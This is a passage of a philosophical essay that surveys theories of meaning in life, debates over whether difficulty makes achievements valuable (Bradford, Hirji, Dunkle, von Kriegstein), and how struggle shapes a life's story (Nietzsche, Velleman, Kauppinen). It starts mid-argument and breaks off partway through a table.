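3. Bad stretches of her life lead to better ones near the end, and the way this happens gives her a "compelling and ideally original life-story".

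A person's life loses meaning the more it is negatively oriented towards the fundamental conditions, or the more it has "narrative disvalue", the kind a story has when it goes badly.

A condition is fundamental if it is responsible for many other conditions. In a summary for Morioka's collection *Reconsidering Meaning in Life* (2015), Metz gives the examples of space-time, gravity and light for the human environment; communication and labour for the development of the species; and character for an individual life. Reason includes every kind of intelligence that people characteristically have and chimpanzees lack. *Fundamentality and Extradimensional Final Value* (Matheson, 2015) notes that reason covers emotions and desires that depend on judgement, as well as thought and deliberate action.

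The theory's best cases are famous ones, such as Einstein using his reason to discover the nature of space-time and Mandela protecting people's ability to govern their lives together. Copying *War and Peace* takes less reason, and counting hairs uses it on something that explains almost nothing else. The theory's generality may be why the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom took it up when he asked what meaning would remain in a world without practical needs.

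In *Conceptualizing great meaning in life* (2013), Landau mainly objects that Metz's theory is too broad, because it implies that merely understanding Einstein's or Darwin's ideas would make a life highly meaningful. Metz can answer that discovery takes more reason than learning, so a good physics student gains less meaning than Einstein did, though perhaps the difference is too small to meet the objection. Landau also thinks the theory is too narrow, because it excludes many other conditions that can make a life meaningful.

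Matheson briefly raises a different problem. If selfishness or violence turned out to explain much of human life, then on a literal reading of Metz, a person would gain meaning by promoting it. Matheson assumes that Metz means only conditions that are good, or at least not bad. That is the sensible reading, but it means that fundamentality alone does not explain worth, because we already have to know which fundamental things are good.

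### The peasant and her great-granddaughter

Kershnar has three main criticisms. The first, close to Hammerton's view, is that meaning may be just one of the goods that make up well-being, like knowledge or virtue. Metz (2014), in *Meaning as a Distinct and Fundamental Value*, replies with the example of a man who takes on a dull job as head of department so that his colleagues can do research. In a starker case, someone gives up her seat in a lifeboat. Both act meaningfully by giving up some of these goods. Kershnar answers that willingness to sacrifice may itself be one of the goods, a virtue whose benefit to the person is outweighed by what she loses, and the examples don't rule this out.

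He also calls the theory a "messy grab bag" of factors, which makes it very hard to rank lives. Metz compares the theory to Kant's ethics, which has one principle with several parts. The comparison works for the clauses about reason but less well for the clause about the life-story, since a person can reason superbly about fundamental matters in a life that ends badly. In his summary, Metz says that the parts of a life and the life as a whole are two independent dimensions of meaning, which is hard to reconcile with a single principle.

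Kershnar objects that Metz's theory is too intellectual. He imagines a peasant woman in a Jewish shtetl who accepts what her rabbi tells her and has a good marriage, three happy daughters and a life full of love and laughter. Her great-granddaughter is a Harvard philosopher and superb violinist who reasons deeply about fundamental questions, but she has a slightly strained relationship with her adopted daughter and much less love and laughter. Kershnar thinks the peasant's life is more meaningful, and that Metz has to rank the philosopher's higher.

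Metz is not sure which life has more meaning, but he argues that the peasant's life has a good deal of it on his theory. Loving someone involves imagining what it is like to be them, acting for their sake, and thinking of oneself as part of a "we", all of which Metz regards as forms of intelligence. When the peasant loves her daughters for their characters, she directs her reason at what explains most about their lives.

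Kershnar replies that children, chimpanzees and people with severe intellectual disabilities can love deeply, and that geniuses do not love better than anyone else. He has the better argument here. Metz may be right that adult love takes intelligence, but if the intelligence were what made it meaningful, a clever mother would get more meaning from loving her child than a less clever mother who loved hers just as much.

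Metz's reply also changes his theory, because his 2013 book did not discuss what is fundamental to an individual. On Matheson's reading of the book, a disposition to care for human beings as such is a fundamental condition, but a disposition to care for one's best friend presumably is not. This wrongly makes love of humanity more meaningful than love of a friend, since most people find more meaning in their friends. Metz's change avoids this problem, but only because it counts everyone's character as fundamental to somebody.

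### A list without a principle

These counterexamples may suggest that no single principle explains what makes a pursuit worth caring about. John Kekes and Reza Hosseini think that the sources of meaning are too varied for one principle to cover them. A pluralist might list love, knowledge, art, moral action, skill and care for nature, and explain each separately. For example, they might say that friendship is worth having because of what friends are to each other, and astronomy because of what there is to know. On this view, we shouldn't expect these goods to share a feature that explains why they are all worthwhile.

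This view fits the cases better than any of the theories above, and it easily accounts for the peasant, the recluse and the rider of horses. Metz answers that we can confidently reject a single principle only after developing the best candidates, which philosophers have only recently begun to do. That gives us reason to keep looking for such a principle, but not to believe that one exists.

Pluralism has its own gaps. A list does not explain why its members are on it, so it gives little help with new cases. Wolf mentions lawn-mower racing, speed-eating and ultimate Frisbee, and admits that people can reasonably disagree about them. Her rule of thumb is that almost anything many people have valued over a long time probably has value. Such lasting appreciation is good evidence of worth but presumably not the source of it, since people seem to have gone on valuing chess because it is good. A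 list also gives a woman with two free evenings a week no way to choose between a choir and a food bank. A single principle would help her only if it could measure both, and it is not clear that Metz's can.

A more modest pluralist could say that worthwhile pursuits usually share several features, such as benefiting someone, rewarding long attention or leaving room to do better. The baker's Saturdays have all three. Counting hairs has none, unless becoming more accurate qualifies as doing better. This view doesn't explain why the features matter, but it does explain why people readily agree about the man with the hairs and argue about the mower racers.

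### Can worth be independent of attitudes?

All these theories assume that a person can be wrong about what is worthwhile. Wolf distinguishes this assumption from the uncontroversial claim that some activities benefit people other than the one who does them. She gives the example of a new lawyer who thinks he is serving justice when he is only helping an unscrupulous company. People can also wrongly think an activity is worthless, and she imagines Bob Dylan's mother thinking that he was wasting his time with his guitar.

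It is not clear what would make it true that a pursuit is worth caring about. Wolf finds the idea that value is part of the fabric of the universe obscure. Agreement within a group doesn't settle the matter either, because a large group can be mistaken just as one person can. Perhaps a pursuit is valuable if a well-informed and sensitive judge would value it. But if the judge's approval makes the pursuit valuable, it is puzzling that an imaginary person's approval can do this when a real person's cannot. If the judge only detects the value, we still don't know what that value is. Wolf calls this an unsolved problem in philosophy.

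Metz sketches an answer that draws on the philosophy of language. People used the word "water" for a certain substance before anyone knew its chemistry, and the word referred to that substance whatever its nature turned out to be. Perhaps "meaningful" similarly refers to a pattern of behaviour whose nature we can investigate. James Tartaglia objects that different societies may have used their words for different patterns, in which case there would be objective facts but no shared standard. Metz admits he has no convincing reply yet, but he suspects that any society that admired something other than reasoning and relating would have been less likely to survive.

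Even if that is true, it explains why people admire these things and not why the things deserve admiration. Michael Ruse and E. O. Wilson start from a similar idea about evolution but draw the opposite conclusion, that our genes have deceived us into believing in an objective morality.

Expressivists don't look for facts of this kind. They hold that someone who says "baking is worth caring about" is expressing an attitude, roughly approval of caring about baking, rather than describing a property of it. This view need not be subjectivist because, as the English philosopher Simon Blackburn has argued about ethics, people have attitudes towards situations in which their own attitudes are different. A woman can imagine a future in which she and everyone she knows adore counting hairs, and disapprove of it now. She expresses that disapproval when she says that counting hairs would be a waste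 of time even if she loved it. An expressivist can therefore say nearly everything that Wolf says, including that people make mistakes. So far, neither expressivists nor anyone else can prove to the hair-counter that he is wrong.

Constructivists have more trouble with the hair-counter. They hold that what is worth caring about depends on what follows from a person's own values once she has made them consistent and learned the relevant facts. On this view the lawyer is mistaken, because he would change his mind if he knew what the company had done. But a hair-counter could be consistent and well informed, and the American philosopher Sharon Street accepts that a perfectly coherent eccentric has reason to pursue what he values. Korsgaard tries to set a limit by arguing that whoever values anything must also value humanity. This would rule out cruelty, but it gives little reason to object to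 counting one's own hair.

The hybrid view therefore does not depend on values that exist apart from all human concern. It does require a standard that an activity does not meet just because a person cares about it. A realist or an expressivist can provide such a standard, but a constructivist like Street can do so only in part.

### Being loved, and resting

Most objectivists think a person has to do something to gain meaning, even if only to deliberate or see things in a certain way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers have recently questioned this. Aribiah Attoe (2024) and Joshua Seachris argue that being loved, and not only loving, can give a life some meaning. Lucas Scripter (2025) argues that mere rest can too.

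When a man with advanced dementia no longer knows who his wife is, her daily visits still seem to make a difference to his life, and not only to hers. A sceptic can say that her love responds to his forty years as a good husband, so the meaning comes from what he did. A newborn baby avoids this objection because she has done nothing yet. Most people would agree that a baby whose parents adore her has a better life than one nobody wants, but they might not call it more meaningful.

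Wolf's account of why people want meaning helps Attoe here. If people want to matter from a point of view other than their own, and not to be alone, being loved meets that need quite directly. The love probably has to come from someone who knows the person, or at least is there to look after her, since a dictator doesn't meet this need through the devotion of crowds who know him only from posters.

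The case for rest is weaker. A nurse who sleeps all Sunday so that she can work on Monday is resting as a means. An old farmer who looks over his fields from his porch in the evening is doing something better, but he is also paying attention to something he loves, which is a quiet kind of engagement. For rest to be meaningful in itself, it would have to be meaningful without such engagement, and then it is hard to see how it differs from the idleness of Wolf's man who smokes pot all day. It is more plausible that rest has conditional final value. The farmer's evening is good for its own sake, but only if his life also includes something to rest from.

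### Making a difference and engaging well

Suppose a volunteer spends a night piling sandbags along a river and learns in the morning that a new barrier upstream would have kept the town dry anyway. Whether his night was meaningful depends on which account of worth is right.

| Account | What the person must do | Must it change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict consequence view | Make the world better than it would have been | Yes |
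| Smuts | Cause something good | No, if he is the cause, even though it would have happened anyway |
| Martela | Contribute to something beyond his own life | Yes, something has to benefit |
| Nozick | Connect with value beyond himself | No |
| Metz | Use reason on fundamental conditions, by protecting, understanding or respecting them | Only when protecting them |
| Wolf | Engage actively with something worthy that he loves | Not always |

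Smuts holds that it doesn't matter whether the same good would have come about without the person. The volunteer saved the town if his sandbags held back the water, even though the barrier would otherwise have done so, but not if the water never reached them. On Wolf's view, he may still have spent the night well in that case, because he was doing something for a town he loved. But this is true only because he had good reason to think the town was in danger. If he had known about the barrier, piling up sandbags would have been a strange way to show his love.

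Some pursuits therefore fare better than others on accounts that require only the right engagement. Someone who loves mathematics can work through a theorem that others proved long ago, because understanding it is a way of engaging with it. Someone who loves her patients has to respond to their needs, so when they need nothing from her, she can keep them company but cannot treat them. The baker is somewhere in between. When the free loaf arrives, he no longer feeds his household, and on a strict consequence view his Saturday baking loses most of its worth. He can still care about good bread and make it well, as long as somebody wants to eat it.

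## Difficulty and the value of achievement

A baker ends up with bread that somebody can eat, but a climber on Everest only gets to stand at the summit for a few minutes. If a helicopter set her down there, she would have the same view with none of the hardship, but few people would think she had achieved anything. In *Featured Philosop-her*, a blog post introducing her book *Achievement* (2015), Gwen Bradford argues that difficulty is part of what makes something an achievement, and that it is good for its own sake. If she is right, a baker who is offered a free loaf still has a reason to bake his own, because the difficulty of baking it has value.

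### What an achievement is

Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult process that culminates in a product the person competently causes. The product can be separate from the process, like a novel, or it can be the activity itself, like a musical performance. The product doesn't have to be valuable. Running a marathon in record time is a great achievement, even though crossing the finishing line has no value in itself.

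Difficulty depends on who is doing the task. Tying shoelaces is no achievement for most adults, but it is one for Jim, who has only one arm. Bradford explains difficulty by effort, which she takes to be a basic notion, familiar to anyone who has dragged herself out of a warm bed. On her account, only effort above a certain intensity counts, since otherwise watching television for long enough would be harder than an hour of exhausting work. The threshold also varies with the kind of activity, and is lower for board games than for marathons. The philosopher Hasko von Kriegstein (2016), in *Review of Gwen Bradford*, finds this variation odd, since every activity belongs to many kinds. A woman who jogs slowly round the park may have done something difficult for a convalescent but not for a runner, and it seems strange that whether she has achieved something should depend on which kind we have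 in mind.

The competence condition excludes flukes. A person who stumbles on a cure for cancer without realising it has done a great deal of good, but the cure is not her achievement. Bradford requires that the person know what she is doing, which roughly means having enough justified true beliefs about how her actions bring about the result. She can't require that the method would reliably work, because many real achievements, such as the development of penicillin or a win against a large field of skilled runners, need luck.

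### Why the product is not enough

On what Bradford calls the Simple Product View, an achievement is worth exactly as much as its product. This accounts well for the value of curing cancer, but it implies that a climber wasted her effort if she could have flown to the summit, since the product would have been the same.

A defender can answer that the climb is itself the valuable end because it displays courage and endurance. Sukaina Hirji's *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2018) reports Bradford's reply that any such answer still explains the climb's value by its difficulty. That reply is a little quick. Courage and endurance do require difficulty, but climbers also value skill on rock and ice, and skill often makes a climb easier. The helicopter example shows that the product can't be all that matters, but it doesn't show which feature of the climb makes it valuable.

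Bradford uses perfectionism, the theory that the good consists in developing and exercising characteristic human capacities, to explain why difficulty makes achievements valuable. Nearly all perfectionists include reason among these capacities, and she adds the will. For her, such a capacity must be one that nearly everyone exercises, almost inevitably, and it must seem worth exercising. A difficult task exercises the will, and doing it competently exercises reason. Because both happen in one process, the achievement is also an organic unity, in Moore's sense of a whole worth more than the sum of its parts. Doing something gruelling and then solving an easy puzzle would not have the same value.

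Every achievement has this value, so Bradford calls it essential. The lives that a vaccine saves make its discovery more valuable overall, but they add nothing to its essential value. Bradford concludes that subsistence farmers and stay-at-home parents lead lives of achievement, although popular culture reserves the term for rich and famous people. A schoolchild who struggles through a sum may achieve something as valuable, in the essential sense, as a brilliant mathematician with a new proof.

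The claim that the will passes the second test is the weakest part of this argument. Von Kriegstein points out that many readers will agree that the will is worth exercising while thinking of something like Kant's good will, which people exercise well by choosing what is right. Bradford means something closer to Nietzsche's will to power, which people exercise well whenever they overcome resistance. Someone may also admire determination mainly for what determined people manage to do.

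### Two novelists

Bradford supports her view with "A Tale of Two Novels", which *Gwen Bradford, Achievement* (Hassan, 2015) quotes in full. Smith writes a novel with the usual mixture of good days, writer's block and pressure from his editor. Jones has the same troubles, but his house also burns down with months of his work in it, his dog dies, his wife leaves him, and he suffers from depression that makes an ordinary day agonising. He finishes a novel exactly as good as Smith's.

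Most people feel that Jones has achieved more. The Simple Product View can't explain this, because the novels are equally good. Since the only difference is that Jones had a harder time, Bradford infers that difficulty itself adds value.

Hassan objects that the story mixes two kinds of difficulty. Some obstacles belong to the task, such as inventing a plot that holds together, and others merely get in its way, such as a house fire. A tennis match on a ruined court with cheap racquets is harder than a normal match, but the extra trouble is only a nuisance and may make the game worse. Weightlifters make their sport harder by adding weight to the bar, never by removing a finger. Because they have other reasons to keep their fingers, Hassan imagines a lifter who temporarily numbs a few of them. It is not obvious that he achieves as much as someone who makes the lift equally hard by adding weight.

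This weakens the inference from Jones's case to difficulty in general. Jones deserves admiration, but perhaps for getting through a terrible year, or for how his life as a whole has gone, rather than for a greater achievement as a novelist. If Smith had chosen a more ambitious plot and worked twice as hard to make it succeed, most people would readily count the extra difficulty as part of his achievement as a novelist.

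### William and Judith

Hirji presses a similar objection with a story adapted from Virginia Woolf's *A Room of One's Own*. William and Judith are siblings in Elizabethan England with equal gifts for poetry. William goes to grammar school and then to London, where he explores the theatre and writes classics of Western literature. Judith does housework, and her family marries her off young against her will. She educates herself from her brother's books and writes a few middling sonnets on scraps of paper.

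On Bradford's account, Judith's achievement has greater essential value than William's if she had to try harder. The account also implies that her achievement would have had less of this value if she had been encouraged and had written much better poems. Hirji finds this implication hard to accept, especially from a theory that values the development of human capacities.

Bradford can agree that William achieved more overall, because the quality of his poems counts towards the value of what he did, but reply that our intuitions are a poor guide to which part of that value is essential. She can also reply that people underrate Judith because they overlook how hard it was for her to write anything at all.

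Hirji answers by supposing that William and Judith put in equal effort. William works at drafting and revising, while Judith struggles to find an hour to write and to persuade herself that poetry is not a silly distraction for a woman. On Bradford's account, their achievements rate the same, even though his is creative and hers is largely psychological. Judith's tragedy is that she never wrote the poems she was capable of, and no amount of effort makes up for that. Bradford's account also leaves achievement almost entirely up to the individual, since a person can nearly always try hard. But a scientist whose jealous colleague contaminates her samples may miss a discovery however hard she tries. Appealing to Judith's unmet goals doesn't help either, because she could then have achieved more by setting more modest goals.

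Bradford's first reply has some force, since William's poems delighted readers for centuries and this may affect our judgement of him. But suppose a fire destroys both sets of poems before anyone reads them. William still seems to have achieved something as a poet that Judith did not. Bradford could rightly say that his poems were better while they existed, but then it is hard to see why the quality of the poems should be inessential to an achievement in poetry.

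### Skill that makes things easy

A second kind of case is harder to reconcile with the claim that achievements must be difficult. The violinist Jascha Heifetz might play a Paganini caprice, one of the hardest pieces in the repertoire, without effort. Bradford accepts that the performance would not be an achievement for him. She adds that it would count as an achievement in a looser sense, because the piece is difficult for talented violinists in general.

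Von Kriegstein (2019), in *On Being Difficult*, answers that only Heifetz played the piece, so it is either his achievement or nobody's. Similarly, if a boy who hates chocolate has to eat a bar of it, his eating is not pleasant in some looser sense just because other boys would have enjoyed it.

Bradford could say instead that the real achievement was the years of practice that made the piece easy. Hirji agrees that the practice was an achievement but thinks the performance is another. If a violinist practises a piece for months and injures his wrist just before the concert, he has achieved less than if he had performed it beautifully. The philosopher Ian Dunkle (2019), in *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value*, gives examples in which there is less practice to appeal to. Sofía moves to rural New England and, during a harsh winter, writes her most acclaimed novel in two months that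 seem to pass quickly and easily. Helga and Liam are painters with the same methodical habits and identical careers until the year when Helga, working no harder than usual, paints a picture that begins a new movement. If the only achievement were becoming that sort of painter, Liam would have achieved as much as Helga.

Bradford's best defence may come from an earlier paper by von Kriegstein, *Effort and Achievement* (2017), which argues that when people admire effortless success, as students do when a friend gets top marks without working, they admire the ability and not the achievement. This is plausible in the student's case but less so for the violinist with the injured wrist, who has all the ability he would have had on stage and has still missed something.

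Hirji therefore keeps Bradford's other conditions but replaces the requirement of intense effort with the requirement that the activity take at least one of the person's perfectionist capacities close to its limit. She suggests, without giving a final list, that these capacities include practical and theoretical reason, creativity, physical ability and the will. A person can fully show some capacities, such as a poet's, only by making something good, and shows others by acting with ease. Aristotle similarly ranked the virtuous person, who does the right thing gladly, above the self-controlled person, who has to force himself.

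Judgements of achievement then depend on the capacity in question. Judith's achievement is remarkable as an exercise of will but not as poetry, while Heifetz's is remarkable as violin playing but not as an exercise of will. Hirji also considers two songwriters, Taylor and Katy, who work equally hard and write the best songs they can, although Taylor is far more talented. Their achievements are equal on both Hirji's and Bradford's accounts. But if Taylor has a concussion and struggles through headaches to write songs only as good as Katy's, she achieves more than Katy on Bradford's account. On Hirji's, she achieves more as an effort of will but less as a songwriter.

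Hirji's account fits the cases well, though she accepts that it gives no overall ranking of Judith and William. Testing a limit is also in some tension with playing with ease, because a violinist who finds a piece easy could presumably do more. Her idea must be that playing it so easily is itself close to the most he can do. That is believable of a concert he has prepared for months, but not of the fiftieth concert of a tour, where her verdict would be close to Bradford's. Similarly, after ten years the baker's usual loaf takes little effort and tests none of his abilities, so on either account he would achieve more by trying a bread he often gets wrong.

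### Other people's effort

Dunkle keeps the idea that difficulty makes achievements valuable but measures it by other people's effort. His method has three steps:

1. Estimate the effort that the average person who does this kind of thing would need to match the performance.
2. Estimate the effort that the same people need for an average performance of this kind.
3. The more the first exceeds the second, the more difficult the performance was and the greater the achievement.

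On this account, the performer's own effort doesn't affect the value of the achievement, so Sofía's easy winter doesn't count against her. One objection is that people's own struggles seem to matter. The guitarist Django Reinhardt lost the use of two fingers of his left hand and still became one of the great figures of jazz. Dunkle replies that Reinhardt had two achievements. One was relearning the guitar, which was harder because of the injury and is a different activity from learning with four fingers. The other was the music he went on to make, which is an achievement by the same standard as any other guitarist's. Dunkle thinks it would be condescending to rate the music higher because of his injury. This is a good answer, and it applies to Jones as well. His year could have been harder than Smith's without his novel being a greater achievement.

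Dunkle also drops the competence condition. If a man follows a dowsing rod through a desert and by pure luck comes upon buried treasure, Dunkle counts the discovery as a valuable achievement, provided the average treasure-hunter would have had to work unusually hard to find it. In support, he describes Jack, an average baseball player who misjudges a curveball, swings lower than he meant to and hits a home run, and Jesuina, who uses the best research and techniques to look for a wreck and finds it, in a stretch of the Pacific too large for anyone to search in a lifetime.

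Jesuina and Jack have both achieved something, but both are competent. Jesuina knows what she is doing, and Jack swings with instincts he has developed over years of playing. Bradford already allows for this kind of luck, so these examples don't show that the man with the dowsing rod has achieved anything. To call his discovery an achievement, Dunkle compares him with treasure-hunters in general, who would have had to work for it. This creates a problem, because the same reasoning would make it an achievement for the helicopter passenger to reach a summit that mountaineers struggle to reach. Dunkle could say that flying and climbing are different kinds of activity, but dowsing is about as different from searching archives and digging.

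Von Kriegstein thinks that two kinds of difficulty matter. One is Bradford's, which he calls hardness. The other is a low probability that an adult with average abilities would succeed. Carrying furniture downstairs is hard, but few people fail at it. Hitting two home runs in a weekend softball game is very unlikely, but it may take no more effort than an ordinary game. He can therefore say that the footballer Lionel Messi achieves more on the pitch than he does, even if they try equally hard. The greatest achievements are difficult in both ways, so Heifetz's effortless caprice is an achievement, though a smaller one than if it had taken great effort.

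Von Kriegstein distinguishes two measures of a person's own effort, the total physical and mental resources she uses and the percentage she uses of what she has available. A child who swims a thousand metres may use no more energy than the Olympic champion Michael Phelps would, but the swim is more of an achievement for her because she uses a much higher percentage of her resources.

His second kind of difficulty needs a rule about which advantages to imagine the average person having. A rich boy who buys an expensive car does nothing difficult, although the average person couldn't do it. Von Kriegstein suggests imagining the average person with the boy's money, but not with Heifetz's talent. Hirji objects that William owes his success both to talent and to the freedom his sister Judith lacked. If he has therefore achieved more than Judith, he is getting credit for his advantages. If Judith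 has achieved more because few people could write even middling sonnets in her circumstances, the theory implies that injustice improved her achievement.

The four accounts differ on four cases. A beginner barely gets through a nursery tune on the violin despite enormous effort. A master plays a caprice easily after months of preparation. A passenger flies to the top of Everest. The man with the dowsing rod finds his treasure.

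| Is it an achievement? | Bradford | Hirji | Dunkle | von Kriegstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner's tune | Yes, because it is hard for her | Yes, if it is near the limit of her ability | Only if the tune is hard by beginners' standards | Yes, because it takes great effort |
| Master's caprice | Not for him | Yes as music, no as an effort of will | Yes, if it is hard for comparable violinists | Yes, because most people would fail |
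| Flight to the summit | No, it takes no effort | No, it tests no ability | Depends on whether climbers count as competitors | No, anyone with a seat would succeed |
| Lucky discovery | No, he is not competent | No, he is not competent | Yes, if the treasure was hard to find | No, he is not competent |

Hirji's and von Kriegstein's conclusions match ordinary judgement best, but unlike Bradford and Dunkle, neither has a single scale on which to place every achievement.

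### The laundry objection

If difficulty is good, it seems people should make everything more difficult. Bradford raises this objection herself, with the example of someone who washes all her clothes in a basin with a washboard. That would be difficult, but surely nobody has a reason to take it up.

She replies that difficulty is one good among many. People have obligations to others and more valuable achievements to pursue, so using the washboard is a poor use of an afternoon. She also points out that people often do similar things, such as baking their own bread or brewing their own beer when they could easily get better bread or beer elsewhere. What people do with their free time is good evidence of what they think is worth doing for its own sake.

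The hobbies are a good reply to the claim that nobody wants difficulty. The appeal to better uses of time is less satisfying, because it implies that a person with a free afternoon and nothing better to do would gain something by scrubbing. Dunkle gives a harder case, in which a writer injects capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, under his skin before he starts an essay. Bradford can reply that the pain will probably make him write less competently. But if he writes just as well, her account implies that he has achieved more, which is very hard to believe.

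Dunkle's account avoids this result because other writers don't inject themselves, so the pain doesn't make the essay more difficult. He admits that it would if most writers did the same. He thinks this is correct, since the rules of baseball also create needless obstacles, and those obstacles make hitting a double an achievement. Thomas Hurka likewise traces much of the value of games to their difficulty. But the comparison with baseball is doubtful, because hitting a double takes skill, while the injection only has to be endured.

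Von Kriegstein counts all of a person's effort towards an achievement, except effort the person believes makes no difference to their chances of success. On this view, a writer's pain adds nothing to his achievement if he knows it is useless. Dunkle objects that a writer might wrongly believe the pain helps, and it would still seem wrong to give him credit for it.

Applied to housework, the rule depends on what the person is trying to do. If she only wants clean clothes and owns a washing machine, she knows the scrubbing is unnecessary. By the same reasoning, the baker's effort is wasted if he only wants bread, but not if he wants to bake. The woman could also want to wash by hand, perhaps because she is curious about old techniques. The difference between the two must therefore lie in what the work requires. Good baking takes judgement and touch, and the baker can always aim for a better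 loaf, whereas scrubbing soon takes little more than persistence. That supports Hirji's view that difficulty usually matters because of the abilities it brings out.

### Evil achievements

Bradford counts an art theft, which can take months of planning and a good deal of nerve, as an achievement. She sees no way to exclude great evils without also excluding small ones, so she accepts that the Holocaust may have been an achievement too. Von Kriegstein notes that she could have said more to those who think "achievement" is already a term of praise. But Bradford's claim so far is only about what the word covers. The more serious worry is that on her account every achievement has some value, because it exercises the will and reason.

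Bradford considers several responses to the problem of evil achievements. One is to weigh the value of the process against the badness of the product. She rejects this because a sufficiently difficult atrocity could then be good on balance. Another also counts the badness of pursuing an evil end, following Hurka's principle that it is bad in itself to pursue what is bad, which she examines in the chapter *Evil Achievements and the Principle of Recursion*. This makes it much rarer for an evil achievement to be good on balance, but doesn't rule it out.

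Bradford could also say that difficulty has no value when the product is bad, but she calls this "schoolmarmish", because an elaborate practical joke that does slight harm would then have no value as an achievement. She instead holds that the process keeps its value, the product keeps its badness, and the combination of the two is bad as well. Von Kriegstein observes that an evil achievement could still be good overall on this view, as Bradford admits, so it is unclear why she worked so hard to avoid the same result earlier.

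The conditional view may still be defensible, because the condition can come in degrees. The worth of a person's effort might shrink as the aim gets worse, so that the practical joker's effort keeps nearly all its worth and a mass murderer's keeps none. Similarly, the surgeon's skill has no redeeming worth when she uses it to operate on a healthy man. Perfectionists will ask why exercising a human capacity should ever be worth nothing, but Hirji's version has the beginnings of an answer. She counts practical reason among the capacities, and her example of exercising it fully is doing a good action for the right reasons. Planning a murder may take all of a person's cunning, but choosing to commit it is a failure of practical reason.

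## Struggle and the shape of a life

In Bradford's example, the novelist Jones loses his house, his dog and his wife while he is writing. Even readers who doubt that these losses make his novel a greater achievement may feel that they make a difference to his life. To say what difference, we need to distinguish struggle from effort, difficulty and suffering, which usually come with it. Effort is the exertion of will, and difficulty is what makes a task require effort. A struggle is prolonged effort against resistance, with setbacks and a real chance of failure. Suffering is pain or distress that a person would rather be without.

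Struggle is different from both effort and suffering. A rock climber who spends an hour on a hard route makes a great effort, but she may be too absorbed to suffer at all. If she succeeds on her first attempt, she has hardly struggled either, but if she falls off the same overhang for three summers, she certainly has. A man in bed with shingles may suffer far more than she ever does, but he makes no effort and does not struggle, because he can only wait for the pain to pass.

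### Wanting resistance

The philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche thought that people want resistance to overcome, not only the results of overcoming it. In *Nietzsche's New Happiness*, Reginster (2007) reconstructs this claim, starting from the French novelist Stendhal's account of how he longed for three years to go to Paris and study mathematics, then was bored when he got there.

Schopenhauer explained boredom as a frustrated desire to have something to desire. Reginster thinks this is nearly right. A prisoner strongly desires to get out, but he is still bored because he can do nothing about it. People also get bored with tasks that are too easy and with achievements they still value. Reginster concludes that what a bored person lacks is challenging activity, and he identifies the desire for such activity with what Nietzsche called the will to power.

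Reginster reads Nietzsche's will to power as a desire for resistance to overcome, whereas many readers have taken it to be a desire to dominate. He argues that someone who wanted only control would be glad to get it without a fight, but Nietzsche writes of "a thirst for enemies and resistances and triumphs". Niina (2014) notes that this is not the usual reading, and in 2012 *The Journal of Nietzsche Studies* published three critical articles on the book in which Reginster develops it. The claim is worth considering whether or not it is exactly Nietzsche's.

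On this reading, a person satisfies her will to power only if three things are true:

1. She wants some definite end, such as winning a tennis match.
2. Something resists her.
3. She overcomes the resistance.

But overcoming the resistance also removes it. A tennis player tries to get rid of everything that stands between her and victory, yet she also wants an opponent strong enough to beat her, and when she wins, the match is over. Reginster calls this the paradox of the will to power. He thinks the desire is still coherent, since she has what she wants while she is winning, even though she can't keep it. Someone who has solved a puzzle can't get the satisfaction back by solving it again, because it no longer offers any resistance. He needs a new and perhaps harder one. Nietzsche welcomed this restlessness and called it a "new happiness", in contrast to the restful kind in which nothing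 is left to want. By this standard, and contrary to Camus, Sisyphus is badly off because he only ever overcomes the same hill.

Nietzsche's claim doesn't seem true of everyone. A gardener who has grown the same beans for thirty years may have no wish to grow anything harder. Even if everyone did want resistance, getting it might not be good, since people want many things that are bad for them. Nietzsche points out that people praise what is difficult, but they don't praise a writer for injecting himself with capsaicin. The first condition is the most useful part of the account. The tennis player can't have the struggle she wants unless she cares about winning, so she can't want only resistance.

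### Two lives with the same total

A struggle takes time, so its value may depend on what comes before and after it. In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), the American philosopher David Velleman compares two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and setbacks in early adulthood, and ends with success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, followed by a disastrous middle age and a miserable old age. Each good or bad moment in one life matches an equally good or bad moment in the other. Velleman gives no figures, but the comparison is easier to follow if we score how well each person is doing in four stretches of twenty years.

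| Life | 0–20 | 20–40 | 40–60 | 60–80 | Total | Total if the years after 40 count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 20 | 34 |
| Falling | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 20 | 26 |

If a life is exactly as good as the sum of its moments, these two lives are equally good. Velleman thinks that most people would prefer the rising life, and Dorsey (2015) is just as confident about a similar example, but the hedonist Fred Feldman holds that the order makes no difference. Velleman argues that if simple addition were right, a happy child would already have accumulated part of a good life by the age of fifteen, which is not how we read the opening chapters of a biography.

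Michael Slote, another American philosopher, explained the preference by giving more weight to what happens later, as in the last column of the table. Velleman objects that enough early happiness could then make up for any later disaster. If the falling life began with a score of 16 instead of 8, it would also reach 34.

He also describes a politician whose years of toil might end with him either winning high office or winning the lottery and retiring. Suppose his well-being over time is 2, 4, 6 and 8 in both lives. No system of weights could then distinguish them, because the same amounts of well-being come at the same times. But the election shows that his struggles were a good investment, while the lottery makes them superfluous. A baker who spends years learning to make a good loaf and then gets a better one free is somewhat like the lottery winner.

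Velleman applies the same idea to misfortune. People think it important to learn from a tragedy. If only total well-being mattered, a man whose friends urged him to do so could reply, "No, I think I'll read a book instead," since an equally valuable lesson from a book would make up for just as much of his loss. Velleman thinks the man has a better life if he learns from the tragedy, even if he is equally well off at every moment, because the tragedy then has a place in his progress, which redeems the loss rather than only offsetting it. Similarly, ten unhappy years of marriage do less to spoil a life if they lead to happiness with the same partner than if they end in divorce and an equally happy second marriage.

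In these comparisons, both versions of the politician toil, and both versions of the marriage begin with ten bad years. The comparisons are good evidence that if a person has to go through hardship, it is better for something to come of it. They don't show that hardship followed by redemption is better than no hardship, and Velleman doesn't claim that it is. On his account, a lesson can cancel the harm of a misfortune, but that is not a reason to want the misfortune.

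### Building on earlier effort

Kauppinen, in *Meaningfulness and Time*, complains that Velleman never explains why a life's story should matter. Kauppinen's own explanation is that a meaningful life merits pride and admiration, which are responses to efforts that achieve something. He describes four lives and stipulates that they contain the same total of momentary well-being.

| Life | Well-being over time | What happens | Kauppinen's ranking |
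|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Work | Rises | Maria looks after a poor family, studies at night and becomes a leading medical researcher | 1 |
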